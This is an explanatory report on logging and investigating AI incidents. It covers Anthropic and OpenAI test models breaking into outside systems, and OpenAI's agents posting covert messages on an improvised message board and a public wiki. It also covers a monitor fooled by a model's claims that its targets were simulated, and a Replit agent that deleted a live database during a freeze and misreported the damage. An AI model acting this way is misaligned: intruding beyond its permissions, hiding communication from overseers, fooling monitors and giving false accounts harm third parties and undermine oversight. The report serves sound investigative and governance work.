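The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic did not start looking until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. That day Anthropic found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cyber tests. By the next day, after reviewing 141,006 runs, it had identified all three incidents. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

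Anthropic had what it needed to discover the incidents soon after they happened, but months passed before it searched for them. Once it had a reason to look, it found them in about a day, which makes the delay look worse. Uber similarly stored videos of its test drivers but seldom watched them. Records can help people prevent the next incident only if someone examines them in time and has the authority to stop the work.

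A simple network log might have revealed the problem sooner. Any connection to an outside address during a supposedly offline test indicates a problem, and software can detect it without understanding what the model is doing. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have checked the network paths before the tests, monitored the runs live, and reviewed their network logs more thoroughly.

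Explaining the incidents required the transcripts, because only they contained the false statement in the prompt and the model's reasoning about each sign that the statement was wrong. Network logs would show that a test machine had contacted a company's server, but the traffic could look much the same whether the model's reasoning identified the server as a practice target or a real system. The transcripts also made the replays possible, because researchers cannot restart a model from network logs.

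The July search covered runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, but the incidents had happened because Anthropic was wrong about which machines were connected. The search missed another set of runs with internet access, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. One of them, from January, contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system and read one person's personal information.

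That model had accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. It tried seven more times before the session ended. It also found the same open route to the internet that the research model later used, so anyone who had read the January transcript closely could have had the route closed months before that incident.

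Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. No team of people could read that many transcripts, so how thorough the search was depends on how well Anthropic's software can read them.

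Monitoring software can make the same mistake as the model it reviews. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, which reviews transcripts after the event, would have caught the incidents. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it treated the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated as true. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. The research model's incident showed the reverse effect, because the monitor caught it only when the transcript included the model's eventual statement that it was doing harm. The actions alone did not trigger an alert. A monitor would therefore need to review each transcript both with and without the model's own account of what it was doing.

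### Two companies with half the record each

In OpenAI's incident, the models broke out of a test environment that was meant to be isolated, whereas Claude had used a connection that was already open. Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on those models broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events, from which the company worked out the sequence of the attack on it and the credentials involved. The company used AI to read the log. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone carrying one out, so it switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

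Hugging Face correctly concluded from this record that the attacker was a system of autonomous agents. It didn't know which model the agents used, and suggested that it might be a hosted model with its restrictions bypassed or a freely available model with no restrictions. It reported the attack to law enforcement. Nothing it published suggests that it suspected a laboratory test. OpenAI had the agents' instructions, which would have explained what they were trying to achieve.

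According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, after reading about the attack, to ask as a customer whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, which at first seemed unrelated to the intrusion at Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files in an account the agents had been using at another company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them during its own response. This made a connection possible but did not prove one, because two intruders can steal the same credentials. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. A week after the intrusion ended, these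 matches together linked the two companies' records to a single incident. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

The companies could connect their incidents only because a few identifiers appeared in both sets of records. Hugging Face had logged actions on its servers and OpenAI had recorded a test, so neither could have found the other's incident by searching for a description of its own. If they had compared server names and accounts when they spoke on 17 July, they might have made the connection three days earlier, provided that Hugging Face had already extracted those details from its log. The attack on Hugging Face was over by 17 July, but OpenAI's agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July.

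### Warnings in OpenAI's older logs

When OpenAI reconstructed the events, it found warning signs going back to May. Early that month, two agents in training runs could not get files they needed. One tried to reach outside systems and failed. The other left a note for any agent that might have the file: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating an improvised message board. By 26 May, some agents had obtained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed, and an internal team had seen both the messages and some of this access.

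On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A second alert followed on 5 July, and responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. OpenAI shut the service down, changed some of its controls and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. Agents were on the public internet again the next day.

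OpenAI's failure differed from Anthropic's because people at OpenAI looked at parts of the record while there was still time to act. Several groups each saw a part and treated it as a separate problem, and the managers in charge of incident response did not understand what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the report as an account of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

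In several of these cases at both companies, the trouble began when a model couldn't reach files or a target that its test was supposed to provide. OpenAI's two agents in May lacked files they needed for their tasks, Anthropic's research model lost its target, and the early Opus 4.6 cut off its own access to its target. Telling models that they can end a broken test without penalty may be an easy precaution. When Anthropic's researchers told the research model this in replays, it quit every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

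eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that by 30 July OpenAI had learned from its review that its agents had entered four more accounts, on four other services, during the same incident. OpenAI said none of these intrusions was as serious as the one at Hugging Face.

OpenAI was slower to disclose another discovery. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the agents had used the site as a message board and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked how OpenAI had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages its agents had posted on public websites over several weeks. It also asked for a list of every case in which agents had escaped containment, citing a Time magazine report that an OpenAI employee had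 said related incidents had been "happening for a while".

Outsiders have had little chance to check such a list against OpenAI's records. The Office of Representative Casar (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 2 September that its reply to an earlier letter was insufficient because the company had not released the logs he had asked for.

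## What the law requires to be recorded, and what privacy law limits

Representative Casar could ask OpenAI for its logs, but a single member of Congress cannot force a company to provide them. An investigator is in a better position when a law already requires the company to keep certain data. The EU's AI Act has a general record-keeping rule, and vehicle regulators have narrower ones. Privacy law limits such records, because a full record of what an AI system received often includes people's faces, illnesses and private questions.

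### Events and data in the AI Act

The Act's logging rule applies only to "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants or identifying people by their faces from a distance. Others are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people identify when the system may present a risk, notice substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

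An event log can be complete without containing the data the system received. Suppose a hospital's model gives a patient a low risk score at 10:00 because a blood result has not arrived. An entry with the time and the score records the event, but nobody could tell from it that the missing result caused the low score. The Act requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", which seems to call for more. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) could reply that Article 12 mentions input data only for one other kind of system. The appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

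The rule would not apply to most of the systems in the earlier cases anyway. Kettle refunds and general office assistance are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, which probably covers the security tests at Anthropic and OpenAI. A sepsis model sold as medical software is likely to be high-risk. The Act leaves cars almost entirely to vehicle law. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the latest amendments, lists the few articles that apply to such products, and Article 12 is not among them.

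### One face search

The exception is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, usually by comparing their faces with a database. For these systems, Article 12 lists four things the log must contain.

In an invented example, a police officer uploads a still from a shop's camera in March 2028. The software compares it with the force's custody photographs and picks out one man. Two colleagues check the result, because the Act normally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

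| Required entry | Entry for this search | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end of use | 14:02 to 14:19 | When the officer used the system | How many searches she ran |
| Reference database | Custody photographs | Which collection the software searched | Which photographs it held that day |
| Input that led to a match | The still | Which picture produced the match | Which pictures produced none |
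| People who verified the result | Two named officers | Whom to question | What they looked at, and whether either had doubts |

The stated minimum does not include the man the software picked out, the strength of the match, the threshold for a match, or the software's version. A sensible provider would log all of these, and the general duty of traceability arguably requires it.

The size of the database and the threshold affect how reliable a match is. Suppose that, at the threshold used, the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. If the man in the still is not among the 500,000 photographs in the collection, the officer can expect 0.5 false matches, and the chance of at least one is about 39% (1 − e^−0.5). With 2 million photographs, she can expect two, and the chance is about 86%. If the collection has grown since the search, a log that contains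 only the words "custody photographs" is not enough to tell which case applied.

The omission of failed searches is harder to excuse. If the officer tried four edited versions of the still before a fifth produced a match, the minimum log would contain only the fifth. Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law reported in 2019 that when a blurred picture of a shoplifter produced no useful match, New York detectives searched with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson, because they thought the shoplifter looked like him. In such a case, an investigator would see the actor's picture in the log and notice at once that something was odd, but she would not learn from the log that the real picture had failed.

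However, there is a good reason to leave out inputs that match nobody. A live system in a railway station scans thousands of passers-by, and if the law required the police to keep every input, they would have to store all those faces. For single searches like this one, lawmakers could require the log to count failed attempts without keeping the pictures.

Other rules fill some of the gaps. EU data protection law for the police already requires logs that show, as far as possible, who consulted personal data and why. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the police to document in the relevant police file each use of such a system on recorded images. They need authorisation from a court or similar authority for a targeted search for a suspect, but may ask for it up to 48 hours afterwards. They don't need it for a first identification based on objective facts about the offence.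 If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search. The deletion protects the person they searched for, but it also removes much of the evidence he would need to show what an unlawful search had found, unless the police file preserves enough of it.

### Six months for logs, ten years for design documents

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers. Both articles allow other law, particularly data protection law, to set a different period.

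Six months is short compared with how long some investigations take. The plaintiffs in the Key Largo case first asked Tesla for the crash data four years after the crash. Anthropic found its January incident in August, by which time a company that deleted transcripts after six months would have lost the relevant one. A longer period may be "appropriate" for a given system, but the provider makes that judgement first, and it may be the party with the most to lose if records are kept longer.

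By contrast, providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. An investigator in the third year can therefore still expect to find a description of the data the system was intended to use, but the record of what it received may be gone.

The phrase "under their control" leaves another gap, because a company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's language model may not hold the log of what its software sent to the model. The amended Act requires the provider, here the company that builds the tool, and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. That agreement could cover the supplier's logs if the provider asks for them.

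Article 26 also requires deployers to make sure that input data is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, to the extent that they control it. This would apply to a hospital that fed its model the wrong ward's data. But the clause does not require the data to be current, and an overnight copy of an order record can be relevant and still wrong by morning. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does require personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date.

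### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. It points out that the definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has happened and does not include near misses. If a hospital model ran for a week without laboratory results and by luck nobody was harmed, the failure would be important to know about, but the provider would have no duty to report it.

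The deadlines run from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a transcript that nobody reads does not trigger them. At Anthropic, they would have started running in July for incidents that began in April.

After reporting, the provider must investigate. According to the European Commission, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. This rule protects the model and its software but doesn't expressly protect the logs, so a provider that let old entries expire while leaving the model untouched could claim to have complied. The Commission drafted guidance and a reporting template in September 2025, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) reports that the consultation closed that November. An explicit duty to stop routine log deletion would be a useful addition.

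American state law applies more directly to the AI laboratories. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. As Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, one clause covers loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face, so that clause would not apply. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour and requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether agents on an improvised message board met that test.

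### New dates and unfinished standards

The AI Act's logging duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that buys face-search software in 2027 may therefore have until August 2030 to comply.

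Article 73, the incident rule, is outside the postponed chapter, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk are inside that chapter, so a provider could reasonably doubt whether it has anything to report before December 2027.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. These matter because a company that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised is presumed to comply with the law. Two standards cover logging. The first, ISO/IEC 24970, is an international standard that describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) shows that the draft was out for a vote from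 November 2025 to February 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported that it had reached the final-draft stage by 5 June 2026. The second, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is a European draft that builds on the first and went out for comment in May 2026.

The European draft has a clause for each of the four face-search entries, so it may settle whether "reference database" means a particular version of the database. It may also mean that ordinary logs include input data. VDE, a German engineering association, says the draft distinguishes changes inside an AI system, such as in sensor values or data, from changes in its users or surroundings.

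Providers will still choose many of the events to log based on their own risk analysis, which is sensible for a standard that has to serve both hospitals and banks. But a company that overlooks a risk may also fail to log the evidence of it. Uber did not plan for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and investigators were lucky that its test car stored far more data than logging the expected hazards would have required.

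### What vehicle recorders leave out

Production cars record less. UN Regulation 157, which many countries outside the United States apply, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway without the driver's constant attention. It requires a data storage system that records when the automation switches on or off, when it prompts the driver to take over, when it begins an emergency manoeuvre, and when it has a severe failure or detects a collision. Each entry has a date, a time to the nearest second and, where relevant, a reason.

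This record shows whether the driver or the machine was driving, which matters a great deal for liability, but not what the machine perceived. In Tempe, such a record could have shown that the automation was on and that it detected a collision. It would not have shown the software's changes of label, several of which happened within a single second.

The American rules concern a different device, the event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of data around a crash. Federal law does not require manufacturers to install one, but if they do, Part 563 of the vehicle safety regulations sets out what it must record, including speed, throttle, braking, seat belts and airbags. In December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) increased the required pre-crash recording from five seconds at two readings a second to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, with an original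 compliance date of September 2027. The EU has required similar recorders in all new cars since July 2024.

Increasing the record from about ten readings to about 200 helps a great deal in reconstructing a collision, but for automated driving it adds detail to the wrong part of the record. In Tempe, the newer recorder would have filled in the timeline's speed column in fine detail but left the columns for labels and predicted paths empty, so nobody could have learned from it that the car was slowing for a turn.

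An NHTSA order also requires companies to report crashes in which automated driving or advanced driver assistance was active shortly beforehand. The agency revised the order in June 2025, giving companies five days to report the most serious crashes. The order does not set a standard for storing what the software perceived.

Two features of Part 563 would be worth copying. If an airbag inflates, the recorder must lock its memory so nothing overwrites the data, whereas Tesla's car in Key Largo marked its own copy of the crash data for deletion. Manufacturers must also ensure that a tool for reading the recorder is commercially available, so a police officer doesn't have to depend on the manufacturer's technician.

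The amount of data does not seem to justify leaving perception out either. Suppose a car tracks 50 objects and stores a label, position and predicted path for each, ten times a second for 20 seconds. That makes 10,000 entries, or about one megabyte at 100 bytes each, which is less than a typical photograph. A list of labels and positions also identifies hardly anyone, whereas video shows bystanders' faces and needs far more space. Manufacturers have a stronger objection, which is that each company's software represents the world differently, and a common format could expose trade secrets or become obsolete.

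### Why privacy law limits the record

The GDPR's data minimisation principle requires personal data in logs to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purposes of processing it. The storage limitation principle allows an organisation to keep that data in a form that identifies people only for as long as those purposes require.

Neither principle demands the smallest possible log. If the purpose is to find out why a refund agent broke the rules, a log without the documents it received is inadequate. But the purpose has to be specific, and "we may need it one day" is too vague because it could justify keeping anything forever. The retailer in the refund example would have to explain why it needs to keep the full text of another customer's order in its log, who can open that text, and when it will be deleted. If that customer asks the retailer to erase her data, the retailer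 has to consider the copy in the log as well as the original.

The vagueness of Article 12 can also make it harder to justify keeping personal data. An organisation needs a legal basis for processing such data, and a legal obligation is one. A police force can cite a clause that requires it to keep the image that produced a match, but a bank that wants to store every document its credit-scoring system received can cite only a general duty to log relevant events. For anything that duty doesn't cover, the bank will probably have to show that its interest in keeping the data outweighs its customers' interest in privacy. The Omnibus states that the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from a few special provisions, so the logging duty does not simply override privacy law. A more precise logging rule would help careful companies keep more, because they would know what they were allowed to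 keep.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

In a New York dispute over ChatGPT's conversation logs, the court demanded the records first and settled the privacy questions afterwards. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had used its articles unlawfully to train their models and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. Other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted the logs as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles in ordinary use.

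OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days after the user deleted it. The publishers worried that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might be especially likely to delete their chats. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice. The order applied even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

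It covered users of ChatGPT's free version and its Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions, along with most software developers who sent requests to OpenAI's models. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, or business customers who had arranged for OpenAI to store nothing.

OpenAI objected that the order made it break its promises to users and covered vast numbers of conversations unrelated to newspapers. It also argued that the publishers had no evidence that people were deleting chats to hide infringement. Judge Wang had asked months earlier whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, and she thought it had not given a workable answer. When a user tried to intervene and called the order a mass surveillance programme, she replied that a private company keeping data for a lawsuit was not mass surveillance. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in June and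 noted that OpenAI's terms allowed it to retain data for legal reasons.

The judges were right that keeping a conversation is different from reading it. OpenAI said it stored the data separately and that only a small legal and security team could open it. Still, someone who deleted a chat about an illness had reason to think it would soon be erased, and for several months this was not true.

Under the GDPR, a legal obligation counts as a basis for processing only if it comes from EU or member-state law, so an American court order does not qualify by itself. If OpenAI obeyed such an order for European users' data, it could come into conflict with the GDPR.

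The parties reached an agreement, which Judge Wang approved on 9 October 2025. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats had ended on 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving chats from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

By then the dispute had moved to what OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers had first sought 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had proposed 20 million. OpenAI later objected to handing over all 20 million, saying that more than 99.99% of them were irrelevant, and offered to search them for conversations that involved the publishers' work. The publishers said they needed complete conversations, partly to answer OpenAI's claim that they had manipulated ChatGPT into copying their articles.

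In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs. She relied on three protections: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would first remove details that identified users, and a court order restricted who could see the material. She also accepted that chats without any copied articles were relevant, because they could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. Judge Stein affirmed the decision in January 2026, finding that the law did not require Judge Wang to choose the least intrusive method.

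The sampled conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. The months of forced retention therefore seem to have added little to the sample, although nobody could be sure of that in May 2025.

### How far the two duties can be reconciled

A sample protects privacy and can still show how often something happens, but it is almost useless for finding out what one system received before one accident. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations, a random sample of 20 million would have a 0.1% chance of including any particular one. An investigator needs the record of the specific incident, so organisations have to keep more than a sample for at least as long as they take to notice that something went wrong.

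How long an organisation should keep its logs depends on how long harm takes to come to light. As an illustration, if the time to discovery is exponentially distributed with an average of 60 days, an organisation that deletes its logs after 30 days will still have the record for 39% of incidents when they are discovered. The figure is 95% if it keeps them for 180 days, and 99.8% if it keeps them for a year. Extending retention from 30 to 180 days therefore adds 56 percentage points but means holding six times as much data. Extending it to a year doubles the data again and adds less than five points.

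Long delays are more common in practice, because some faults are much harder to detect than others. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Logs of those incidents are the most likely to expire before anyone asks for them.

For cars with automated driving functions, German road traffic law requires stored data on whether the driver or the system was in control to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. This works because a collision is hard to miss. The Copilot fault and the tests at Anthropic produced no such signal, so an organisation that uses agents needs other triggers to stop deletion, such as a customer's complaint, a connection to an outside address during an offline test, or a read of a file that a policy should have blocked. Each trigger should preserve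 only the affected runs and let everyone else's data expire.

Restricting access helps stop employees from reading logs out of curiosity. An organisation can require two people to approve each access and can log the access itself. But the data can still leak, and a court can order the organisation to produce it regardless of internal rules. Removing names offers limited protection, because people describe themselves in conversation, and Sidhu and colleagues mention research on ways to re-identify people in supposedly anonymous data. Removing names can also damage the evidence. In the refund case, the investigator has to know that one of the orders in the agent's input belonged to a different customer. Replacing names with consistent codes would preserve that fact, provided that someone trustworthy held the key.

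These measures resolve much of the conflict for cars and face searches, where a small set of data is enough to answer most questions and a specific event shows when to preserve it. They work less well for assistants and agents, whose input is mostly people's own words. Keeping full records of every user for six months is intrusive, but 30 days will often be too short. Someone also has to stop the deletion in time, and that person usually works for the company whose conduct is in question. An automatic lock, like the one on an airbag recorder, removes that discretion for incidents that software can recognise.

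## What a record of an agent's data should contain

Keeping logs for longer helps only if they contain what an investigator will need, and people have not yet agreed on what that means for agents. When an agent does damage, its user often starts by asking the agent what happened.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an American investor who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, whose service lets people write and run programs in a browser. He posted about the project as he went. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his approval, but it then ran commands that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and roughly as many companies.

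The agent answered Lemkin's questions with the explanation that it had "panicked" when a query returned no data. It also gave him the incorrect information that he could not restore the database, but he tried anyway and succeeded. He had already complained that the agent had filled a database with invented people and misreported its test results. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically keep live databases separate from development databases.

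### Why an agent's explanation is not a record

Lemkin could test the statement about restoring the database, which was false, but not the statement about panic. When a user asks a language model to explain an earlier action, the model runs again on the text now in its context window, including the question, and produces an explanation that fits that text. It has no stored account of the computation behind the earlier action. If compaction has replaced the early steps with a summary, the explanation is based on the summary.

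The wording of a question can also change an agent's answer. In Anthropic's replays, Opus 4.7 usually said it was authorised to enter a company's system, then conceded that it was not when researchers asked who had given permission. An angry user may get a confession for the same reason, and that confession would be no better evidence than the agent's earlier denial.

In the Replit case, a good record would have shown, without help from the agent, whether the instruction to freeze was still in the model's input when it issued the destructive command, what the query before that command returned, and which permissions allowed a development tool to delete live data.

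Agents' accounts of their own actions were still unreliable in 2026. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes an agent at Oracle's cloud business that investigates faults in computer systems. The agent reported that it had searched the Montreal region, but its request specified Ashburn, Virginia. The paper mentions no damage, but an engineer who relied on the agent's account would have thought it had searched Montreal. Anthropic's monitoring software made a similar mistake on a larger scale when it accepted Mythos 5's repeated claims that its targets were simulated.

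Vispute and Kadam still want to keep agents' explanations, which they compare to the case notes doctors write about their own work. The comparison is a little generous, because a hospital can question or discipline a doctor who writes a false note, which gives doctors a reason to be careful. But an explanation can help an investigator find something worth checking. It belongs in the record as one of the agent's outputs, marked as unverified.

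### From flight recorders to reviewability

In 2017, before today's agents existed, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store the robot's sensor readings and relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why an accident happened. The data from Uber's car in Tempe was close to what they proposed.

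An agent chooses many of its sources during the task, so its designers can't list in advance what to store the way a robot's manufacturer can for the sensors it has fitted. They can only require the software to store whatever data the agent receives, along with where it came from.

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues proposed "reviewability", which extends the record from the machine to the organisation around it. They divide automated decision-making into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and want records from every stage. For a single decision, these would normally include inputs, outputs, time stamps, software versions and any exceptional events. Records from commissioning would cover the system's purpose and the risks managers considered. In the refund example, they might show why somebody gave the agent access to the retailer's whole customer-service store when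 it needed only 201 items.

Cobbe and colleagues ask organisations to record information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will review it, rather than to record everything. Indiscriminate recording takes a lot of storage, endangers privacy, and can make the important entry hard to find among thousands of others. Finding it has become easier since 2021, because software can now search huge collections of transcripts, as Anthropic did with 481 million. But the privacy problem has become worse, because so much of an agent's input consists of people's own messages and documents.

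### Logs, system documentation and tools

For agents, Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep three categories of information: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools.

The activity logs should cover the inputs and outputs of each component, including the model and the scaffolding. In the refund example, the retrieval software's log might list eight items found, while the model's log lists seven received. An investigator would then know that one item was lost between the software and the model, which a single log for the whole agent could not show.

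System documentation includes the exact version of the model, changes to the software around it, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies. Investigators need these to reconstruct an incident. In severe cases, Ezell and colleagues would also give them access to the model itself, on the developer's premises if necessary.

Tool information covers what each tool could do, what it returned, which errors occurred, and how the agent gained access to it, for example with the user's password, the developer's password, or an account the agent created. Ezell and colleagues also want the record to include the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. If a shopping agent buys two kettles, for example, the investigator needs to know whether one was already in the basket.

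Some of this information never reaches the company that runs the agent. A browsing agent's log may consist of screenshots, which do not show what the user agreed to in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues suggest asking users to share such details voluntarily, as many programs do after a crash. Sidhu and colleagues warn that deployers may be unable to monitor the context users supply.

Security investigations need further entries. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report on a compromised agent should contain. The additional entries are every read from and write to the agent's memory, messages between agents, and the chain of people and agents who passed the task along. The report should also state whose identity the agent used for each action, because an agent acting as a user may have different permissions from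 one with its own account.

Memory matters because an attacker can plant an instruction there long before it has any effect, and the text may be gone by the time anyone investigates. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore recommend storing the full context in a form that resists tampering.

The list includes the tokens that agents use to prove their identity to other systems. Storing a working token in a log would be dangerous because anyone who read the log could use it. Recording an identifier instead would let investigators trace the token without exposing it.

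A company can keep all this without publishing it. Ezell and colleagues would put software versions, tool descriptions and redacted logs in an incident report, and reserve the complete logs for investigators who ask for them. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that if reports had to include everything, someone could attack a company just to force it to disclose its secrets.

### The Agent Execution Record

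Vispute and Kadam propose a standard format called the Agent Execution Record. It begins with the event that started the task, the versions of the agent and model, the permissions, and the documents the agent retrieved. Each later step contains the tool call and its result, along with the agent's stated intent, its observation about the result, and what it inferred. The record also includes successive versions of the agent's plan and the evidence the agent cites for its conclusion.

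In one example, an agent investigates why programs cannot connect to a database. It checks the server's name, finds that one of three machines is not accepting connections, revises its plan, and concludes that the machine ran out of memory. The first entry in the record lists three passages the agent retrieved, their identifiers, and their total length of 2,840 tokens (the small units of text that language models process). The principle is to record what entered the context window rather than what the agent could have queried.

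This gives investigators the data delivered to the agent, but the identifiers in the example have no version numbers. If an engineer later edits one of the passages, its identifier will lead to text the agent never received.

The example also shows why a record must keep each tool's output beside the agent's description of it. In the first step, the agent looks up the server's name and receives three network addresses. It reports that all three are "responding", and later rules out a network fault because of this step. But a name lookup only returns addresses and does not contact the machines at them, so the result supports neither statement. Someone who read only the agent's observations would think it had tested the network.

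To check the agent's account, Vispute and Kadam capture its actions separately. One program sits between the agent and its tools and copies each request and response. A second logs the commands the agent runs, and a third detects files the agent creates, changes or deletes. The agent can read these logs but has no permission to alter them. After the task, another program compares them with the agent's own record to find invented actions, hidden actions and requests that differ from the agent's description, such as the one that named Ashburn. It then gives the record a score between 0 and 1.

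A high score means that the agent reported its actions accurately, but not that its stated reasons were the real ones, as Vispute and Kadam acknowledge. It also leaves some questions about delivered data unanswered. The file watcher detects changes to files, not reads, and the command log might show that the agent ran a script but not which files the script opened. The scaffolding may also shorten a tool's response before the model receives it. To capture the delivered data, software has to copy each request as it is sent to the model, as Xu and colleagues did in their study of agents' memory.

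Vispute and Kadam have used the format with a working agent, but they have not yet done most of their planned evaluation. They have not shown how often the comparison catches errors or how many it misses.

### Why investigators need reachable data as well

Recording what an agent received should usually take priority over recording what it could have read, because only the data it received can have influenced the action through the model's input. A list of everything the agent could have read would also be long and mostly irrelevant.

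She would still struggle to explain why something was missing. Suppose the policy page with the 30-day refund limit never reached the model. If the agent had permission to read the page, the search probably failed to select it. If the agent lacked permission, a better search would not have helped. The delivered data is the same in both cases, but the repair and the person responsible for it are different.

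A record of reachable data also shows the limits of the possible damage when the log of delivered data is incomplete. If an agent's account could not open the payroll folder, an investigator can rule out a leak of payroll data through that account even if half the log entries are missing. In the Replit case, the agent's permissions were arguably more important than anything it read. An agent without permission to delete live data could have received the same input and done far less harm.

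Pustozerova and colleagues want a record to include both the tools available to an agent and the tools it used, and both the freedom its designers allowed it and the freedom it exercised. They draw a comparison with phone apps, which often request more permissions than they use.

Vispute and Kadam's format emphasizes what was retrieved, but its opening entry also includes a short statement of permissions. The software writes that entry only once, so it becomes wrong if an administrator withdraws or extends a permission halfway through the task. Sidhu and colleagues list changes in permissions among the details that monitoring should preserve.

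The record does not need to list everything the agent could have read. For the refund agent, it can instead store the permission settings and the version of the retailer's catalogue. These few lines identify all 5,201 items the agent could reach, as long as the retailer keeps its old catalogues.

### A record for the refund agent

The table applies these proposals to the invented kettle refund. The entries add a few invented details.

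| Field | Entry | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The customer's message in full | Shows what she asked for |
| Intended data | Specification, version 3: 200 published policies and the customer's own order | Identifies items that did not belong |
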